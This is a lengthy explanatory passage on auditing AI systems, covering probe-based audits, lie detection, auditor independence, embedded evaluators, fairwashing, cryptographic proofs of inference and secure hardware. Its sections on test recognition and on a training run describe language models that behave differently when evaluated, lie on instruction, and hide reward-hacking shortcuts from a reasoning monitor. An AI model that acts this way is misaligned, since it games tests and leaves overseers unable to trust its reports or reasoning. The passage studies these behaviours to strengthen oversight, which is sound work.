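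The researchers trained a probe to carry out an audit task in place of a human auditor. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it got and how much of the audited model it could see. The first level of access was the model's final answer. The next was its raw score or word probabilities, followed by its hidden layers, the successive stages of internal calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

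The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap, here the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, some of which treated the groups alike and some very differently. The probe was given between 4 and 100 queries to a classifier, half from each group, and the answers. For all but the smaller probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (the largest possible gap is 1). A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

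This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and anyone who can see the outputs can calculate it. The main limit is the number of queries. If a tool selects about half of each group, and a checker simply counts the results of n queries split evenly between the groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is roughly

gap ± 1.96/√n

With 100 queries, that is 20 percentage points either way. With 10,000 it is 2 points.

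### Faked answers

The second task was to catch a developer that cheats by running a different input from the one the auditor submitted and reporting that result instead. For instance, a vendor of interview software might receive a deaf applicant's recording and return the score of a similar applicant who can hear. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they chose a substitute input that was as similar as possible to the original but received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

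They scored the probes by AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives every answer a suspicion score, and its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faked answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If two faked answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the faked answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one faked and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

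Probes that saw only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of probe size or number of queries, because a yes-or-no prediction contains no information about the input that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it still holds information about the input that later layers have lost. Even with all of these, the average was only about 0.69. For probes that saw more than the predictions, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

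This remedy can fail because the developer also supplies the activations and could fake them too. Goyal and colleagues consider that much harder than changing a single answer, but an auditor would need a good probe and many samples to detect the faking. Cryptographic methods may be able to rule out such substitutions without giving the auditor access to the model's internals.

### Detecting lies

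For the third task, the researchers used four existing language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the instruction was to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

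Averaged over the models, the results were as follows. The first figure is approximate.

| AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one hidden layer therefore helped more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added at most 0.01 to the score, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. But results differed considerably between models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, compared with 0.78 on Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, deeper layers continued to help, and more transcripts could make up for missing access. An access rule that regulators base on tests of one model might therefore be wrong for another.

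A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 still raises many false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so about 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. An auditor could use it to choose which replies to examine, but not to prove that a model lied.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. These included a model denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and a model describing itself as the opposite of what it had said earlier. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than chance for two of the models. More transcripts made performance on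 new kinds of lie slightly worse on average, and more access also made it worse for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help when a model lies without one.

These figures need some caution. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and a few dozen artificial neurons, far smaller than commercial systems. The lie detection task used real language models, but the lies came from a benchmark. Many of the charted results are the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with only one try would probably do worse. A better method, though, might get more out of the same access. The experiment also left out retraining the model, reading its training data, and choosing each query based on earlier answers, which are some of the main reasons auditors ask for more access.

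The first finding is probably the safest to apply elsewhere, because it follows from the arithmetic of averages. A regulator that wants to know whether hiring software treats groups differently should insist on many queries before it pushes for access to the weights. It has good reason to demand more than queries if it wants to know whether a developer's answers are genuine or whether a language model has hidden behavior.

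### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor with ideal access may still write a false report. The best evidence of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required heavily polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system and left the rest on the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff then returned to some of these plants to repeat a random fifth of the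 auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits.

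The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. The repeat measurements, or back-checks, must have made lying riskier. If back-checkers repeat one reading in five at random, there is an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that they will repeat at least one of an auditor's ten invented readings.

New York City's bias audits resemble the old system in Gujarat, since the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. That doesn't prove that the auditors lie, but the city could run a cheap experiment by assigning auditors at random for a year and having a second auditor recalculate one audit in five from the original records. Such back-checks would also work for transcription errors, since a second laboratory can play the same recordings. They would be less useful for judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because two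 honest experts may disagree about that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Brundage and colleagues describe how, until recently, most outside assessments of the most capable models relied on public information and products. When a developer gave assessors more access, it usually did so under a private contract and could influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors published.

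On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then also assesses whether it works. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

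The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not specify what the auditor may see, who pays, or whether the public learns the result. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm to write a confidential report for its board.

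Two companies have since announced more specific arrangements with embedded evaluators, who are outside checkers working within a developer. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, would get access like that of employees. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These are the main terms of the three arrangements:

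| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | No terms | No terms |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreed with each assessor | Within the agreed scope | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

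Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a large improvement on the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI's offices in August investigating the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

In all three arrangements, the company chooses its own checker. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it used free computing credits from them. Taking no payment removes much of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors were under, but METR can still lose its access, which would harm its work because it exists to study the most capable models.

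AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets out the least they think companies should offer. They want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, private conversations with staff and a direct line to the board. They also want evaluators to have protection from lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report, with no payment depending on the findings. They would let companies redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

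The signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. By that standard, Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, looks like a doubtful choice. In December 2025 the consulting firm announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its business clients, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

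METR's first results since it began working inside Anthropic show both the value of deep access and its main drawback. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research could leave less time to make new models safe. No outsider could measure this speedup by querying Claude.

In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR was allowed to read the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than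 two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

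Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

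Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The redactions are a good reason to ask, but they are not inevitable. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their strongest internal models for a pilot project, including the reasoning the models write before they answer. METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to the conclusions. A second evaluator with the same access, free to report whether it agreed with METR, would help readers without revealing secrets to competitors.

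### Compulsory audits

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. Illinois passed the first state law requiring independent audits of large developers of the most capable models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028, so they will not cover models released before then. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations", and the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also provides for independent evaluation.

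A law can require audits without specifying who chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, yet under the old system most of the plants that exceeded the particle limit still got a clean report. To avoid this, lawmakers could have a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. With so few companies to audit, this would be simple to administer.

Governments could also assess AI systems themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that one proposed framework would need a new industry of private assessors. It thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. Government assessors would certainly be more independent of the developers, but a government that wants its country's companies to win a technological race has its own reasons to prefer favorable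 results. It also has to compete with those companies for staff.

### Levels of assurance and the auditors' own auditor

"Independently audited" can mean anything from a week with the public product to a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make clear how much an audit establishes. At the first level, the best that existed in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as the baseline for all developers of the most capable models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

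METR's access at Anthropic seems to go well beyond the first level, but the second level requires more than access. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover security against theft, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions. They also want each finding to expire automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, for instance after a major update.

Someone also has to check the auditors. In accreditation, a separate body examines whether an auditor is competent and free of conflicts of interest, and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialties. They would put a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above it, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The government would approve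 the non-profit's standards. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and make people wait before moving between an AI company and the firms that audit it.

Many of the people who call for more auditing would benefit from it. Desai, who asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" in criticising the White House accord, runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, which developed the AIUC-1 standard. People from several of the same organisations signed the letter on embedded evaluators. Their experience makes their advice useful, and conditions such as a ban on payment for favourable findings would restrict them too. Their advice deserves more scepticism when they say that companies must buy a particular kind of certificate,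 or that only accredited firms should do the checking.

That last restriction would be harmful if it applied to all outside checks. The journalists who tested Amsterdam's welfare model had no accreditation, and neither did the six researchers who collected New York's bias audits. It would be better to require accreditation only for audits that a company uses to show it has complied with a law.

### Deep access for a few, or thinner access for many

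Giving deep access to only a few evaluators appeals to developers because they have to trust fewer people with their secrets, but the public then depends on a small group with its own blind spots. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can therefore compare the two, but if it overlooks a kind of risk at one company, it may well overlook it at the other.

For faults that show up in outputs, having many checkers can make up for each one checking in less depth. Suppose a team inside the company has a 60 per cent chance of finding a certain fault, and each of 50 outside teams has only a 5 per cent chance. If the outside teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. In practice many teams try the same things, so the chance would be lower. Still, a crowd of contestants outdid Nasr and colleagues' automated search.

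Adding more outside checkers doesn't help when a company keeps the evidence private. They could not have found the estimate in Anthropic's private report, and in Goyal and colleagues' second task, predictions alone did not expose a faked answer, however many there were. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Outsiders can repeat a test of a public product but not METR's reading of a document that Anthropic has redacted.

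A developer can offer both kinds of access, and the AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for both. Its signatories see embedded evaluators as a complement to greater transparency and broader access for independent researchers. If companies cite their embedded evaluators as a reason to refuse everyone else access, ordinary faults could get less scrutiny than before.

Deep access is less practical for ordinary business software. Five leading developers can each host six evaluators, but there are far too many vendors of hiring tools for that, and each customer may set up the same tool differently. Most questions about fairness don't require it anyway. If vendors had to let qualified researchers run 10,000 test applications a year through the software, free of charge and without a ban on publishing the results, researchers could measure a gap between two groups to within about two percentage points,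 and vendors would not have to reveal any model weights.

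## Making sure the evidence is genuine

Researchers can measure a gap between two groups precisely with ten thousand test applications, but the result applies only to the software that processed them. The vendor may have connected the researchers to a different model from the one used for real applications, or the software may process tests differently from real applications.

A developer can make a system behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test laboratories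 had measured correctly, and researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

### Known test data

A vendor that knows the test data in advance can fit a model to that data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that were more than 99 per cent accurate on the auditor's data and less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh data from the same population. They did the same for fairness on three public datasets, where the demographic parity gap between men and women was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 afterwards. A gap close to 1 means that one sex nearly always got a yes and the other nearly always got a no.

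They had trained these models by the standard procedure, but on data they had constructed around the audit data. Standard statistical tests regularly failed to tell the two datasets apart. In some experiments, knowing a small fraction of the audit data was enough. Most of the models were decision trees, which can easily memorise individual cases. The results for neural networks are preliminary.

### Altered answers

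A company can also show checkers a different system from the one its customers use. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and had shown them a version of the app with cars that did not exist.

A company may be able to pass an audit by altering a few of its system's answers. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. If the vendor changes ten of the women's rejections to acceptances before sending the results, the ratio rises to 0.80. The vendor has altered only 5 per cent of the answers, and none of them looks odd by itself. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) argues that an auditor whose only source is an interface the company provides for the audit cannot detect any alteration that meets the fairness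 threshold. The audit then shows that the interface complies, but the service itself may not.

An auditor who already knows something about the task is harder to fool. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor has a set of plausible models and becomes suspicious if the company's answers don't fit any of them. The company's best strategy is to change as few answers as possible. A tool that selected only 10 of the 100 women would need 30 changes to reach a ratio of 0.80, so the worst tools are the hardest to disguise. Auditors have good reason to keep their reference data secret, so that the company doesn't know exactly what they expect.

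Manipulation is also harder to detect in some kinds of model than in others. If a tool's score is a weighted sum of five facts about an applicant, an auditor can work out the weights from the exact scores of five suitably different applicants. The auditor can then predict every other score, so an altered answer would be inconsistent with the rest. A model that can memorise thousands of exceptions isn't constrained in this way. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) derives conditions under which no audit can resist manipulation efficiently, and tests leading models for data in tables. It finds that companies with large-capacity models can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, and concludes that regulators need more than black-box access. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support this conclusion, since only probes with access to more than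 the predictions could detect swapped inputs.

"Fairwashing" also covers misleading explanations, which is how Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used it in 2019. Many simple rules can imitate a complicated model fairly well, and a company can search through them for one that looks fair. It might say that its tool rejects applicants with less than two years' experience. That rule could match 95 per cent of the tool's decisions even if the other 5 per cent were all rejections of experienced women. An auditor should check whether an explanation matches the tool's decisions equally well for each group.

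### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because the large amount of text it is trained on shows what tests look like.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work for users. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Newer models have since replaced these.

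The result depends partly on the choice of records. Which model produced a real-use record accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and every judge rated records from Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this effect. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models consider the possibility unprompted or act on it.

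The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Both can be right, since the effect may be small on average but large for particular models or tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Li and colleagues, earlier researchers found that models without written reasoning mentioned a test less than 1 per cent of the time.

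A test can make a model look better or worse than it is. The model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation is real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. That was probably the right decision, but it leaves the public without a result.

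A checker with white-box access may be able to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. However, they knew what they had trained the model to do, and an auditor of a commercial model would lack that knowledge.

### Penalising what a checker can see

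Checkers often read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning may include a plan to cheat on the task. This works only as long as the reasoning matches what the model does, and training can cause a mismatch.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental example. In a small training run that did not contribute to any product, the process that scored the model's work had access to its written reasoning, so a penalty for taking shortcuts also discouraged the model from writing about them. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

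If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A checker who only counted suspicious phrases would have concluded that the model had improved.

Google also had a comparable run in which the scoring process could not see the reasoning, and talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but the penalty was tested in only one small run, so other models may not respond as strongly. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An auditor who relies on written reasoning should ask whether the developer trained on it, and should also look for shortcuts in the finished work.

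### Fixing the model before the test

Cryptography can rule out some kinds of cheating. The simplest tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The vendor runs the model's weights and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the auditor. Changing even one weight would produce a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second model that produces the same string. The random number prevents the auditor from confirming a guess about the contents.

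The commitment has to cover everything that affects the result, including the cut-off score and the code that prepares the applications. It also has to come before the vendor sees the test data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for cryptographic audits and found six at least partly vulnerable to their attack. In several cases, this was because the designers had not specified this order or had suggested using public data. The proofs in these schemes were mathematically valid, but the vendor could have fitted the model to the test data.

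Luck and colleagues' remedy is for the vendor to send its commitment before the auditor draws fresh data, and to produce its proof afterwards. The vendor sees these data during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next version.

### Proving a result without showing the model

If the vendor is willing to reveal the model it committed to, the auditor can run it. A vendor that wants to keep the weights secret can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model gives a certain result on certain data without revealing the weights.

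These proofs depend on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the vendor states that multiplying A by B gives C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The auditor can instead choose a random column of numbers r and check whether

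A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes 3n² multiplications. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. If C is wrong, the two sides can still be equal by chance, but the probability is at most 1/p, where p is the number of values each number can take. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a p of about 2.1 billion for the model's own numbers and a much larger range for the random challenges. The vendor must fix C before learning r, or it could choose a wrong C that passes.

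In a full proof, the vendor chains many such checks, from the model's answer back through every layer to the committed weights and the auditor's data. The vendor uses lookup tables for steps other than multiplication and addition. To keep the weights secret, it masks the values being checked with random numbers in a way that still lets the checks work.

### One fairness audit from start to finish

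Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points.

1. The vendor and the auditor agree on the measure, the cut-off score and the rule for passing.
2. The vendor commits to the model and publishes the commitment.
3. The auditor randomly draws 20,000 applications from men and 20,000 from women, none of which the vendor has seen.
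4. The vendor runs the committed model on them. It selects 10,000 men and 9,600 women, so the rates are 50 and 48 per cent and the gap is two points.
5. The vendor produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives these totals on these applications.
6. The auditor verifies the proof and publishes the result together with the commitment.

With m people in each group, the chance that the measured gap differs from the true one by δ or more is at most

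2e^(−mδ²)

For m = 20,000 and δ = 0.02, this is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. The auditor could require a measured gap of three points or less, so that a tool whose true gap was above five points would pass less than once in 1,000 audits. This tool passes with a measured gap of two points. An honest vendor whose tool had a true gap of four points would probably fail, and would need a larger sample to show that the gap was no more than five.

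This bound holds for any model, so it requires more data than the approximate confidence intervals used earlier. Luck and colleagues use a similar bound for error rates, and 10,000 cases give the same precision of two points.

### What proofs cost for language models

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Three newer systems are much faster.

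*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof method designed specifically for audits. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The fairness check compares the model's prediction errors on texts about or from two groups, rather than selection rates. The reported times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete audit might take longer.

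Solberg's system, Sable, proves every word of a reply, but it is not zero-knowledge. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The FlashProve figures in the table come from Solberg's comparison. A token is a word or part of a word.

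| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens | Proving time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | 512 | 41–59 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 batches of 1,024 | about 220 seconds | Yes |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the proving time of a range of published systems at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. FlashProve's figures work out to about 0.009 seconds per token. Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but not the same kind, so the times are only roughly comparable.

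At these speeds, the example audit is affordable. If each application is 4,096 tokens long (roughly 3,000 words), Sable would need 92.5 seconds for each of the 40,000 proofs. That is about 43 days on one processor, or one day on 43 processors. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the total would be $2,560. But Solberg also estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so a vendor that wants to keep its weights secret could not safely complete even this one audit. If the weights are public, an auditor with a suitable processor could rerun each application in about two seconds and would not need a proof.

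FlashProve suits a closed model better. If each application is 1,024 tokens long, it would take a little over four days on one processor. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply, which is enough if the tool answers "yes" or "no". For longer replies, FlashProve can check every token by a looser standard, but it doesn't detect when a provider has cut a reply short.

Proving every reply is still too expensive for most purposes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model. But if a provider had to prove only one randomly chosen reply in 1,000, its computing costs would rise by 7 to 9.5 per cent. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the checker had chosen.

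Some proofs need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves only some of a model's layers, chosen at random after the provider has fixed its record of the whole calculation. If a provider swapped the entire model, checking almost any layer would reveal it. If it tampered with one layer out of 80 and the checker tested eight, the chance of catching it would be only 10 per cent. The largest test was a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method that takes milliseconds, but its security depends on an assumption about how the internal values of different models differ, as well as on cryptography.

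The proofs also require changing the model slightly, because they need exact whole-number arithmetic and language models normally use rounded decimals. Sable's version of one model had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. If a provider proves results for the whole-number version but runs the original for its customers, the proof doesn't apply to the model those customers use.

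Zero-knowledge audits of large language models are now practical as an occasional check, though mainly for organisations with expert staff. FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic demonstrated on a Meta model, not on Claude. Solberg notes that Anthropic has formal proofs for its protocol, but has only tested the programs that carry it out, not formally proved them correct.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When a program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the program's code and signs a statement containing the hash. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. This process is called attestation. If the agreed program also hashes the model and the test data and includes those hashes with the results, the checker can tell which model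 produced which score.

The model runs at close to its normal speed because the chip doesn't have to produce a proof of each calculation. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated the idea by running standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside such hardware, so that neither the auditor nor the developer had to reveal its secrets to the other.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a technology company's analysis, considers attestation usable now for showing an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment. But for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the guarantee excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap in an audit, because the company under examination often owns the building where the chip is. Auditors can reduce the risk by using a machine in a data centre that the company doesn't control. They must still trust the manufacturer, which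 they don't have to do with a zero-knowledge proof.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment to use the same model in testing and in deployment doesn't help against a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, because the tested model really is the one in use. A zero-knowledge proof of its answers would also be valid. Volkswagen could likewise have committed to its software before the emissions test and kept that commitment, since its cars ran the same test-detecting software in the laboratory and on the road.

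A proof about 40,000 applications doesn't show that they resemble those a particular employer receives. If the auditor used applications from office workers, the result may not apply to warehouse staff. A proof also can't show that the criterion is right. A valid proof of how well the health-care algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed that cost was the wrong measure.

The public also needs evidence that the committed model is the one in use. Proofs or attestations of individual replies can provide this, but only for the part of the service they cover. For example, an employer might run the committed model and then apply its own cut-off, or filter out applicants before they reach the model.

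### Cheaper checks

Unannounced tests work against both Volkswagen's and Uber's kinds of cheating. A checker sends test cases through an ordinary customer account, spread over time and mixed with other requests, so that the company has no obvious reason to treat them differently. The cases must also look real. EvalDetectBench can measure how easily models recognise a particular test, so checkers can find and rewrite the cases that look artificial. Unannounced tests don't require the company's cooperation, but they are difficult when every application goes to a real employer, whose staff would waste time on invented candidates.

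A checker can test whether the audited model and the public service give the same answers by sending some of the audit cases through the public service. If the vendor altered 5 per cent of its answers in the audit, sending 59 randomly chosen cases gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one difference. This works if the software always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often don't, so the checker has to send each case several times to both the audited model and the public service and compare how often each answer appears. A difference may also have an innocent cause, such as an update since the audit. And if the vendor recognises the repeated cases, it can alter its answers again.

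The most robust comparison is with what happened to real people, because the company can't change its answers for the checker without also changing them for everyone else. Suppose an audit reported an impact ratio of 0.95, but an employer's records show that the tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women. The ratio in use is then 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.78, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. This would justify asking the vendor to rerun the audit on the employer's own applications, with a commitment and a proof, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because the employer's applicants or settings may differ from those in the audit.

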